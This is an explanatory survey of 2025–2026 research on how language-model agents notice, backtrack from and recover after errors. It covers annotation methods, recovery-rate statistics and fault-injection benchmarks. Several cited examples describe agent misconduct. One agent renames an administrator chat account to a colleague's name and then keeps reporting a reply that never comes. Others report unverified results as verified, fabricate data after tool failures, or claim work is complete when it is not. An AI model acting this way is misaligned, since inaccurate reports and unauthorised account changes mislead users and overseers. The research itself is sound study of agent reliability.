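# How language-model agents behave after an error: measuring backtracking and recovery

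## Errors, recovery and backtracking in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model with software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, editing files, running programs or filling in forms. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents make mistakes, and their tools sometimes break. An agent may then notice the problem and fix it, go back and try another approach, repeat the same action, or carry on as though nothing had happened. Researchers discuss this behaviour as error recovery, self-correction and backtracking, and most of the measurements date from 2025 and 2026.

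Evaluations usually score an agent on whether it finished the task. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, points out that this marks a run as failed whether the agent never noticed the problem or noticed it but could not get around it, although the two cases call for different fixes.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, selects and sends the model's input, runs the actions specified in the model's output and records what happened. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the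 result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of cycles for one request.

Each pass through the cycle is a step, which consists of reasoning (if the model writes any), one action and an observation, which is the result of the action. The trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of the steps. The context is the text available to the model when it generates its next action.

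Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the loop into a formula. Let $g$ be the goal of the task, $o_0$ what the agent sees at the start, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the reasoning, action and observation at step $i$. The trajectory after $t$ steps is then

$$\tau_{\leq t} = (o_0, (r_i, a_i, o_i)_{i=1}^{t})$$

and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi$, its policy, which depends on the goal and on the trajectory so far:

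$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$$

The second line shows why one wrong step can affect every later one: the step enters $\tau$ and becomes part of the input to each choice that follows. In Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so nothing drops out until the conversation grows too long. The harness then compacts it, replacing the full history with a shorter version. That may not help, because the shorter version can still contain the mistaken belief.

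Errors also persist through the environment. A file that the agent deletes at step 5 is still missing at step 50, whatever the context contains. The agent may get no sign of the error for a long time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Failure as a Process* that a single incorrect decision can affect many later actions unnoticed before it shows in the outcome.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example a run from a simulated software company that has both problems. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The belief that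 Alex had received the question remained in its context and shaped each of those turns, and the agent never restored the account's original name in the chat system.

### Errors and failures

An error is a step that leaves the agent's beliefs or the environment wrong for the task, while a failure is a run that ends without meeting the task's goal. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome.

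Wang and colleagues borrow a finer vocabulary from the older field of dependable computing. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to. Suppose a search tool returns last year's price list. The stale list is the fault, the agent's wrong belief about the current price is the error, and a purchase order with the wrong total is the failure. The term "fault" is useful for describing experiments, because researchers often introduce faults deliberately to see what an agent does next.

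Many errors never lead to failure. An agent may mistype a command, read the error message, fix the typo and finish the task. A run can also reach its goal but do harm on the way. Wang and colleagues note that an unauthorised disclosure of information is a safety failure whatever the final answer, so whether a run counts as a failure depends on what the task's rules include.

### Loud and quiet failures

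Tools also fail, in two ways that the agent has to handle very differently. A loud failure returns an explicit error message, while a quiet failure returns a plausible result that is wrong or incomplete.

Kraishan's experiment includes both errors that produce an error message and quiet errors that don't. When a service times out, a tool has disappeared, or a call fails because someone has renamed one of its parameters, the model only has to read the error message. In the quiet case, the call succeeds and the result has the right format, but a number is off by 20 to 60 percent or a list is missing an item. To catch that, the agent has to compare the result with something else it knows. For example, a fuel tank's reported contents may exceed its capacity, or a list may be shorter than it was a moment earlier.

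The harness partly determines which failures an agent can see. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. According to *Errors*, a page of the protocol's developer documentation, the model receives tool errors and can recover from them, but it never receives protocol errors. Whether the agent sees a given failure can therefore depend on how a programmer classified it. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted proposal to the protocol, reclassified one common failure, a call with invalid inputs, as a tool error so that the model could see what was wrong and send a corrected call.

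### The stages of recovery

An agent recovers from an error when its own later steps remove the error or its effect on the task. This process can be split into five stages: the error occurs, the agent notices that something is wrong, it works out what, it changes course, and the damage is undone.

Duan and colleagues mark three of these points in recorded runs: onset, recognition and recovery. They count recognition only when the agent acknowledges the error in words or takes an action clearly aimed at correcting it. Kraishan's test of noticing uses only the agent's words, so an agent that registers a problem but writes nothing about it counts as not having noticed. In this literature, "noticing" describes recorded behaviour, not what goes on inside the model.

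One run in ReInBench, Duan and colleagues' collection of annotated runs, shows the whole sequence on a small scale. The agent was looking up a flight on Delta's website.

| Step | What the agent did | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field | The error occurs |
| 4 | Typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into the address bar | The error continues |
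| 5 | Recognised the problem | The agent notices and diagnoses |
| 8 | Reopened Delta's site to resume the query | The change of course removes the damage |

Here, noticing the error and diagnosing it happen together, since an agent that sees its text in the wrong box has very little left to work out. The agent caught the error two steps after making it and needed three more to return to the airline's site. Recovery in this sense covers only the local mistake. The agent could still have picked the wrong date later, and Duan and colleagues treat success on the whole task as a separate question.

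A run can break down at any of these stages, and Wang and colleagues give examples from failed runs. At the earliest stage, the agent receives evidence against its belief but never mentions it. Sometimes the agent mentions the evidence but carries on unchanged. In one run, an agent assigned to verify results remarked that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

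An agent can notice that something is wrong and still misdiagnose it. Typically, it sees that it is going in circles and makes a new plan, but the plan keeps the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop returns in another form. An agent can also diagnose the problem correctly but have no way to proceed, for instance because the only tool for the job no longer exists. Even when an agent switches to a good plan, it may leave the earlier damage unrepaired. If the agent in the chat example had realised its mistake and written to the real Alex Turner, the administrator's account would still have had the wrong name.

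Agents sometimes recover from an error without showing that they noticed it. Duan and colleagues describe a hypothetical shopping agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement. It keeps switching between the two pages, learning nothing new, then picks the right product and moves on. The agent has recovered because it left the loop, but no step in the record shows that it recognised the problem. A study that looks only for phrases like "I made a mistake" will therefore miss some recoveries.

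### What an agent can do after an error

The possible responses are not many:

- Retry the action, in the hope that the cause was temporary.
- Correct the action, for example by fixing a misspelt file name, and send it again.
- Undo the step and return to the state before it.
- Take another route to the same goal, with a different tool or a different plan.
- Stop, and report the problem to the user or to another system.
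- Repeat the action with no reason to expect a different result.
- Press on as if the step had worked.

Real systems divide the possible responses to an error differently. *GRACE* (2026) describes an agent that designs particle-physics experiments. After a failure, a language model reads the circumstances and selects one of seven strategies, including retrying, skipping the step, substituting another tool, regenerating an earlier step and escalating the problem. Skipping is a deliberate way of continuing despite the error, and may be reasonable if the step was optional.

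A sensible retry and a pointless repetition can look identical in a log. Whether a retry is sensible depends on the cause of the error. Retrying may work after a timeout, but not after the tool has been deleted. Kraishan counts runs of calls to the same tool separately from runs of calls with exactly the same arguments, a useful precaution because an agent that varies its arguments may be searching for a version that works.

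Stopping looks like defeat but it can be the best response available. If an agent states that the data is unavailable, somebody downstream can still fix the problem, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues. Pressing on can end in fabrication, where the agent asserts a specific result that it never obtained, and then nobody knows there is anything to fix. (The paper applies the words "loud" and "silent" to these two endings. "Loud" and "quiet" in the sense given above describe what the tool returns to the agent.)

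### Backtracking in reasoning and in the world

Backtracking means abandoning the current line of reasoning or action and returning to an earlier point to try another. Backtracking in reasoning and backtracking in action require very different amounts of effort.

The first kind takes place in the model's written reasoning. Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer or act, often try one approach, find that it does not work and go back to an earlier step. A model might try to factor an equation one way, see that the numbers do not fit and switch to another method. This uses tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write, and therefore some time and money, but it changes nothing outside the text. In Bolin's account of Codex, the model's reasoning and its tool calls reach the harness as separate items, and only the tool calls can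 alter files on the user's machine.

Backtracking in the world starts after an action has taken effect, so it is not always possible. The agent can restore an edited file if an earlier version exists, but it cannot take back a message that a colleague has already read. Rollback means restoring a saved state of the environment, the context or both. Restoring only the context can make matters worse, because the agent loses its record of actions that still stand. If it has already made a payment, for example, it may well make it again. A restart, in which the agent abandons the run and begins the task again, has the same weakness unless the environment also returns to its original state.

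*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a tool returns to the agent from what the tool does to outside systems. In one example, an agent renews a subscription for 1,200. The payment service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. The agent tries again, and the customer pays twice. If the agent had only been writing text, trying again would just have used a few more tokens. The paper therefore classes the effects of actions as reversible, compensatable (a later action can make up for them, as a refund does) or irreversible.

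### The main test beds

Research on recovery often uses four sets of tasks. SWE-bench gives the agent a software project and a real problem report from GitHub, then runs the project's tests to check whether the agent's changes solve the problem. Terminal-Bench sets command-line tasks inside containers, which are isolated software environments, and scores each run only by testing the final state. OSWorld has the agent carry out everyday computer tasks in browsers and desktop applications. The fourth set is multi-turn function calling, in which the agent handles a series of user requests by calling simulated services, such as travel booking or share trading, that keep track of every change it makes. Kraishan uses the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard for these tasks.

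## Labelling errors and recoveries in recorded runs

The most direct way to study recovery is to read runs that agents have already produced, mark the errors and follow what happened to each one. These errors arose naturally, so they are the kind that agents make. But nobody knows in advance where the errors are, and two people reading the same run can disagree about whether a step was wrong and whether the agent corrected it. The measured recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the labelling rules researchers set before they start reading.

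### What counts as one error

Duan and colleagues count error events. An event begins at the first step where the error appears and ends when the agent recovers or the run stops, and one run can contain several. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead label individual steps correct or incorrect, and call the earliest incorrect step the run's first mistake. A step is an error only if it is a decision that changes something rather than just observing the environment, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The second condition excludes mistakes that are visible only in hindsight. For example, an agent that follows a wrong command in a manual has not made an error if it had no reason to doubt the command.

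Counting every mistake in a run gives a different picture of agents' difficulties from counting only the first. A language model sorted the mistakes in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied into types. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, make up 45 percent of all mistakes but only 24 percent of first mistakes. Mistakes in reasoning and planning make up 35 percent of all mistakes and 46 percent of first ones. The full count therefore suggests that agents mostly struggle to carry out commands, rather than that they mostly misjudge the problem, as the first mistakes suggest.

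One error can also appear at several steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3-Max was changing an airline booking. It offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline's rules required the same cabin on both flights. The same plan appeared at steps 25, 27 and 31, and the paper treats these as one error because all three steps break the same rule. Across the whole run, this grouping reduces 15 signs of error to 9 errors.

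### A written test for recovery

For each error event, ReInBench's annotators wrote down what evidence would show that the error, or the obstacle it created, was gone. They marked the recovery at the first step that met this criterion. The agent could meet it by returning to an earlier state or by taking another valid route to the same goal.

The annotation instructions in *ReTerm* (2026), a project that trains command-line agents to recover from errors, are a good model for a recovery criterion. An annotator may mark an error as recovered only if the run shows the error, the corrective action and later evidence that the correction worked. An attempted fix is not enough, nor is the agent's claim of success or success on the whole task. If the evidence is inconclusive, the annotator chooses "Uncertain".

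The rule about task success matters because a run can pass the task's test without correcting the original error. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, saved the state of runs just after a natural error and let other models continue from there. On AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of those left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. In customer-service tasks, by contrast, Llama-3.3-70B with repair guidance corrected 10 of 18 fixable errors but never recovered completely, which also required finishing the task and telling the user about the error.

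Rahman and colleagues define recovery as solving the task after a first mistake. This is easy to score and suits their interest in whether a run still succeeds, but it doesn't measure whether the error was removed.

Some errors can't be fixed, and an agent should not lose marks for failing to fix them. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues looked for a fix for each of their 129 errors. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved from the environment's code that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be fixed.

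### Repeated attempts and recurrences

Suppose an agent types a wrong file path four times, gets it right on the fifth attempt, and later makes the same mistake and fixes it immediately. Duan and colleagues count repeated failed attempts as one error, and count a recurrence as a new error only if it follows a verified recovery. By their rule, this run has two errors and two recoveries, a recovery rate of 100 percent. A researcher who counts every wrong step would find five errors, two of them followed directly by a fix, a recovery rate of 40 percent.

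Dokme and colleagues found that an open-weight model with repair guidance corrected the error in 57 runs of function-calling tasks, but later undid its correction in 10 of them. Under the ReInBench rule, each of those 10 runs would count as a recovery followed by a second error. Under a test applied only at the end of the run, they would count as having no recovery. Either rule is defensible, but they produce different rates from the same record.

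### Agreement between annotators

If two people apply the same instructions to the same runs, their labels should match. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

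In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that repair software with a visual interface, agreement between annotators depended heavily on the question. Two annotators labelled the same 32 runs. They agreed in 31 cases on whether the agent edited the code before looking at the relevant behaviour (kappa 0.939), but in only 15 on whether the run showed an implementation error or an incomplete repair. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 30 percent of the runs for the second question, so its kappa is only 0.240. Many of the disagreements about interpretive labels like this one were between "not observed" and "unknown", a distinction that written instructions can make clearer.

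Recovery seems to be harder to label than error. Qi and colleagues had three people examine every step of 50 failed runs from two existing collections. Agreement among the three, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.538 on whether a step was an error and 0.378 on what became of the error. To answer the second question, an annotator has to trace every later use of the mistaken belief. The study kept only labels on which all three agreed, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably leaves out many real errors.

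### ReInBench

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench from existing recordings of agents doing desktop and web tasks. The desktop runs come from OSWorld and use Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The web runs come from Online-Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks, and use OpenAI's GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. After discarding runs with incomplete or inconsistent annotations, they had 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors.

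| Setting | Model | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| Desktop | All three | 986 | 1,202 | 659 | 54.8% |
| Web | GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

The models did not make their errors on the same tasks, so some of the differences in their rates may come from the tasks. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, the rates were 43.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7 percent for Kimi K2.5. The gap between the two Claude models is almost the same as in the overall rates. Kimi's rate is eight points lower than its overall rate, which suggests that easier errors partly explain the higher overall rate.

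Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps from the start of the error on the desktop and three on the web. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. In 73.3 percent of the desktop cases with a visible moment of recognition, they then fixed the error within two more steps. But a few recoveries took much longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, about a quarter, the annotators found no point at which the agent recognised the error. Duan and colleagues also use the data to predict which errors an agent will fix unaided.

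### Why pooled rates mislead

Adding up both settings gives 725 recoveries from 1,403 errors:

$$\frac{659 + 66}{1202 + 201} = \frac{725}{1403} \approx 51.7\%$$

The pooled recovery rate of about 52 percent is a weighted average, and neither setting has a rate close enough to it to support the general claim that agents recover from about half of their errors. Desktop errors make up 86 percent of the weight because the researchers collected more of them. With equal numbers of errors from each setting, the same agents would have had a pooled rate of 43.8 percent.

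The desktop figure itself pools errors from three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest recovery rate and made nearly half of the desktop errors. It made almost two errors per run, compared with about one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fewer than one for Kimi K2.5. The unweighted average of the three models' recovery rates is 57.5 percent.

These runs don't establish that recovery is harder on the web than on the desktop, because the web runs used a different model and harness and left less evidence. The desktop recordings include screenshots, while the web recordings contain only text, feedback on actions and some details of the page elements the agent selected. An annotator who can't see the page may not be able to confirm a recovery that happened.

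Combining different kinds of error into one recovery rate can be even more misleading. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) labelled errors in 5,600 runs of ten recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4. Agents fully recovered from 655 of 729 faulty tool calls (89.8 percent), but from only 7 of 962 verification errors, such as claiming that the work was complete when part of it was missing. The combined rate for all six error categories is 31.2 percent, but almost none of the categories has a rate near that. The difference is not surprising, because a faulty tool call usually produces an error message, while an agent often has no later step in which to correct a faulty final check.

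Pooling runs from different kinds of task can reverse a comparison. Rahman and colleagues asked whether agents that noticed their first mistake went on to solve the task more often. In software engineering, 76 percent of runs succeeded whether or not the agent noticed. In command-line tasks, 18 percent succeeded when the agent noticed and 16 percent when it didn't. When the runs are combined, noticing appears harmful, because most of it happened in the command-line tasks, where agents rarely recovered anyway.

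For all these reasons, recovery rates from different studies do not belong on one scale:

| Study | What it counts | What it accepts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Error events | An observed state meets a written criterion | 54.8% desktop, 32.8% web |
| Rahman and colleagues | Runs with a first mistake | The run solves the task | 30.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | Wrong steps in failed runs, leaving out the one that decided the failure | A later step revisits and replaces the mistake | 61.9% |
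| Yao and colleagues | Labelled errors of six kinds | Complete recovery from that error | 0.7% to 89.8% |

The 61.9 percent in the third row excludes the 50 errors that decided the failures, which helps explain why it looks high for runs that all failed. If agents repaired none of those errors, including them would lower the rate to about 54 percent.

### First mistakes and what follows them

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, 565 on software repairs from SWE-bench and 102 on analyses of biological data. The first two groups used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the first mistake occurred.

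With a label on every step, they could measure how errors cluster. Their ratio compares the chance of a wrong step after a wrong step with the chance after a correct one:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{step } t \text{ is wrong} \mid \text{step } t-1 \text{ was wrong})}{P(\text{step } t \text{ is wrong} \mid \text{step } t-1 \text{ was correct})}$$

In software engineering tasks, agents got 3.0 percent of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one, a ratio of 13.7 using unrounded percentages. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent, a ratio of 10.9. The researchers conclude that a wrong step makes the next one far more likely to be wrong.

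That may well be true, but the ratio cannot establish it, because runs differ in difficulty. If each step had a 1 percent chance of being wrong in nine runs out of ten and a 60 percent chance in the tenth, and no step influenced the next, the ratio would still be about 15. Most wrong steps would come from the bad run, where the next step is probably wrong too. The real errors were also concentrated. Of the 1,851 command-line runs, 1,022 contained no wrong step and the other 829 contained 6,257. Some of this clustering surely reflects errors that carry forward, as in the airline booking, where the impossible upgrade led to a series of failed payments, but how much is unclear. Comparing steps within the same run would help to separate the two explanations, although difficulty can also vary within a run.

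The study also found that annotators had labelled the last step correct in about 84 percent of the failed software and command-line runs (the text gives 84.1 percent and a figure caption 83.5). The share was 70.7 percent in software engineering and 87.6 percent in command-line tasks. A person who checks only the last step would therefore miss most failures.

However, the definition inflates this figure. In 588 failed runs, about 43 percent of all failures, the annotators found no wrong step. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that built up gradually. These runs necessarily end on a correct step, so they count as silent failures even though they contain no marked error for the agent to hide or overlook. In another 343 runs, the agent made at least one mistake but still solved the task. The recovery findings are also less settled than the rest of the paper. Rahman and colleagues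 call them "directional" in the discussion, and the posted text still contains a placeholder for further analysis.

### Runs that end too early

If an agent reaches a step limit or declares the task finished, any error it was still working on counts as unrecovered. This lowers the measured recovery rate and makes recovery look faster than it is, because slow recoveries are more likely to be cut off.

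Suppose an agent makes ten errors, five that need two steps to fix and five that need twenty. If every run stops ten steps after the error, the measured recovery rate will be 50 percent and the median recovery time will be two steps. With enough time, the agent would have recovered from all ten, with a median of eleven steps. The medians in ReInBench have this weakness because they cover only errors that agents fixed before the recording ended.

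One remedy is to choose a window, say ten steps, and report the share of errors fixed within it, counting only errors followed by at least ten steps. But agents often end runs themselves, and an agent that stops early after wrongly declaring the job done has effectively failed to recover. The window can leave these failures out. It therefore helps to report separately how many unrecovered errors were in runs that hit a step limit and how many were in runs that ended with the agent declaring success.

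### Labels drafted by language models

Long runs take a long time to read, so most large studies have a language model draft the labels. In ReInBench, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash annotated the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every draft label, and where the models disagreed, they reread the whole run and settled the labels together. They could see the models' labels and explanations while they checked, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between them.

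Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's suggested labels affect the people who review them. In their experiment, 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations, some by themselves and others with suggestions from GPT-4. The majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent without suggestions and by 81 to 87 percent with them. GPT-4's accuracy score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its output was the same. Annotators also agreed with each other more often, with all five agreeing on 8 percent of labels without help and on 38 percent when the interface highlighted the model's choices.

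The annotators in this experiment were crowdworkers labelling themes in conversation, where several answers can be reasonable. Trained researchers who check whether a file exists should be harder to sway. But judging whether an agent "recognised" its error is more like labelling themes than checking for a file. The experiment also shows that a high kappa means less when all the annotators saw the same draft. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for two people who both started from drafts by Claude Opus 4.6. The annotation screen Rahman and colleagues publish for the biology runs also shows suggestions from a model, with an instruction to verify each step independently.

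Reviewers may also miss errors that the draft leaves out, because rejecting a wrongly flagged error is easier than finding one that no model flagged in a run of a hundred steps. The measured recovery rate will be too low if models tend to overlook small errors that the agent fixed in passing, and too high if they tend to overlook inconspicuous errors that it never fixed.

A better check is to have people label a sample without seeing the model's labels. Yao and colleagues did this with two annotators and 100 runs. The annotators assigned identical sets of error labels in 97 percent of the runs, and each matched the model about as often. This supports the study's labels for error type, but the test did not cover its judgements about recovery.

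### Association and cause

Duan and colleagues infer from ReInBench that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. They paired each recovered error with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0 percent of pairs when both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5 percent when the types differed.

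An agent that learns from its recoveries would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that learns nothing and recovers from some types of error more often than others. Suppose an agent always recovers from 80 percent of wrong-field errors and 40 percent of file-path errors, whatever happened before, and makes both equally often. A pair enters the data only if the agent recovered from the first error, so two thirds of the pairs begin with a wrong-field error. The agent then recovers from the later error in 67 percent of same-type pairs and 53 percent of different-type pairs, so the selection of pairs creates a gap without any learning. The observed gap is twice as large, but real recovery rates may also differ more between types than in this example.

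Counting every pair adds to the doubt, because an agent that makes the same trivial slip five times in one run, and fixes it each time before the next, contributes ten successful same-type pairs. The evidence on speed is a little stronger. Among same-type pairs in which the agent recovered both times, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4 percent of cases, compared with 52.5 percent for different-type pairs. But ties count in favour of learning, and they are common when most recoveries take two or three steps. A fairer test would compare the later errors with errors of the same type, made by the same model, that did not follow a recovery.

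The link between recovery and finishing the task needs the same caution. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent where they recovered from some, and 20.6 percent where they recovered from none. The partial-recovery group probably contains more of the difficult tasks, because a run needs at least two errors to belong to it, while one is enough for either of the other groups. This may be why partial recovery appears no better than none. Easy tasks also make an agent more likely both to fix its errors and to finish. To find out how much recovery itself contributes, an experimenter would have to start many runs from the same state, with the same error, and repair it in only half of them.

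## Injecting faults to measure recovery

Researchers can cause an error on purpose and watch how the agent responds. They then know what went wrong and at which step, and they can put the same error into many runs and leave it out of others. Comparing the two groups shows how much the error harms performance, which recordings of natural errors rarely show. But in a careless test, researchers can mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the error, or include runs in which the intended error never occurred.

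### What to break, and for how long

Experimenters can inject a fault at almost any point in the agent loop. They can remove a tool, alter what a tool returns, start the agent in an environment that an earlier run damaged, give it a history that contains a wrong action, or corrupt the model itself. The first two are easiest because they need only a layer of software between the agent and its tools.

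Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a fault-injection layer for the Model Context Protocol. It has separate settings for what fails, how long the failure lasts and which calls it affects. A permanent fault affects every later call to the tool, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. The duration determines whether a retry can succeed.

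To choose a realistic mix of faults, the team had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussions from public projects that build tools for the protocol. In the mix, 71.2 percent of faults return an error message, 19.1 percent return wrong or unusable content, and 9.7 percent delay the response or prevent it. Permanent faults make up 91.3 percent, which is probably too many, since people report a persistent bug more often than a brief outage, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress test. Under it, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

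### Making sure that the fault fires

Some tests draw faults at random. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does so at each tool call, which resembles real outages but exposes long tasks to more faults than short ones. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes the same property in its own benchmark. If each step has a probability $\lambda$ of a fault, the chance of at least one fault in $n$ steps is

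$$1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

With $\lambda$ at 10 percent, a five-step task has a 41 percent chance of containing at least one fault, and a twenty-step task has an 88 percent chance. An agent that works in many small steps will therefore look more fragile than one that works in a few large ones, even if it handles each fault equally well.

Researchers can instead attach the fault to a particular tool or call, but it won't fire if the agent never makes that call. Random faults can also fail to reach the agent. In 55 of the 450 fault runs that Iannillo and colleagues analysed (12.2 percent), the agent met no fault. The task-completion score fell by 60 percent with these runs included and by 67 percent without them.

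Leaving them out can also bias the result. In 17 of the 55, the agent called no tools and still gave an answer that the automated judge rated as plausible. An agent that avoids its tools never encounters a tool fault, and readers should know how often that happened. It is best to report both figures, along with the share of runs in which the fault fired.

### Comparing with fault-free runs

The injection software may disturb the agent, for example by slowing its tools down. Iannillo and colleagues therefore ran every task three ways: without the software, with the software passing everything through unchanged, and with the software injecting faults. The first two conditions gave similar results, so the software's presence alone does not explain the fall under faults.

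Agents also vary from run to run, which can make a raw recovery rate very misleading. Suppose an experimenter injects a timeout into 100 runs of a task and counts a run as recovered if it ends in the same state as an earlier fault-free run. If 60 runs pass, some of the other 40 might have ended in a different state even without the timeout.

But two fault-free runs can also end in different states, because the model's output is partly random. In Kraishan's experiment they ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Measured against that baseline, the timeout's effect is

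$$60.0 - 63.3 = -3.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

With 100 runs, chance alone moves the rate by about 5 points either way, so this experiment has not shown that the timeout did any harm. When a tool was missing, however, Kraishan measured a rate of 39.9 percent, 23.4 points below the baseline.

Correcting for fault-free performance can also reverse a ranking. If one agent scores 60 percent after a fault and 63 percent without it, and another scores 70 percent after the fault and 95 percent without it, the second has the higher raw recovery rate but loses 25 points to the fault, compared with 3 for the first. The fault-free runs have to cover the same tasks as the faulted ones. If a fault fires only when the agent gets far enough to call a certain tool, the faulted runs will include too many tasks the agent handles well.

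*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces the variation in another way. It records every tool response in a clean run, then reruns the agent with exactly one of those responses changed. Calls that the agent did not make in the first run go to the real tools. A developer can then modify the agent and test it against the identical fault. On a Llama model, the weakest of the five agents tested, adding automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 cases in 10 to all 10. On stale data, the pass rate stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every fix tried, as one would expect if the tool returns the same old figure each time.

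### ToolMaze

To judge whether an agent can switch to another route after a fault, a tester needs tasks with more than one valid route and must know all of them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, designed the benchmark ToolMaze to meet this requirement. They wrote 270 simulated tools and had language models combine them into 400 tasks. Each task starts as a graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose arrows show which results feed into which later calls. A language model then turns the graph into a user's request. Because the graph comes first, the researchers can list every valid route in advance.

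The tasks have four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks in each:

- C1 is a single chain of five to seven calls, with no alternatives.
- C2 includes a step that the agent can do in another way, for instance with a second weather service.
- C3 offers a choice between whole sequences of tools.
- C4 combines several such choices in one task, with an average of 11 calls.

Every task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. Zhu and colleagues classify the faults as explicit or implicit, and as transient or permanent. An explicit fault might be a "service temporarily unavailable" message if it is transient, or a notice that the tool no longer exists if it is permanent. For the implicit faults, a language model generates correctly formatted results that common sense should show to be wrong, such as a negative price or a count of ten items next to an empty list.

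The fault affects whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent calls first, and the others keep working. This way, the agent can't avoid the fault by luck, and it has a working alternative if the task offers one. Every model receives the same faulty response on the same task.

The recovery rate covers only the runs in which the fault fired. For a run $\tau$, let $p(\tau)$ be 1 if the agent met the fault and 0 otherwise, and let $r(\tau)$ be 1 if it used a valid recovery strategy. Then

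$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\sum_\tau r(\tau)\,p(\tau)}{\sum_\tau p(\tau)}$$

Valid recovery strategies are retrying after a transient fault, taking another route, and stopping when the task has become impossible. An agent can recover in this sense and still fail the task later.

The recovery cost measures wasted tool calls. Let $c$ be the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, $c^*$ the smallest number that would have sufficed, and $s$ equal to 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if not. The cost of one run is

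$$C(\tau) = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}\, s$$

If four calls would have been enough and the agent succeeded with eight, the cost is 0.5. Any failed run costs 1.

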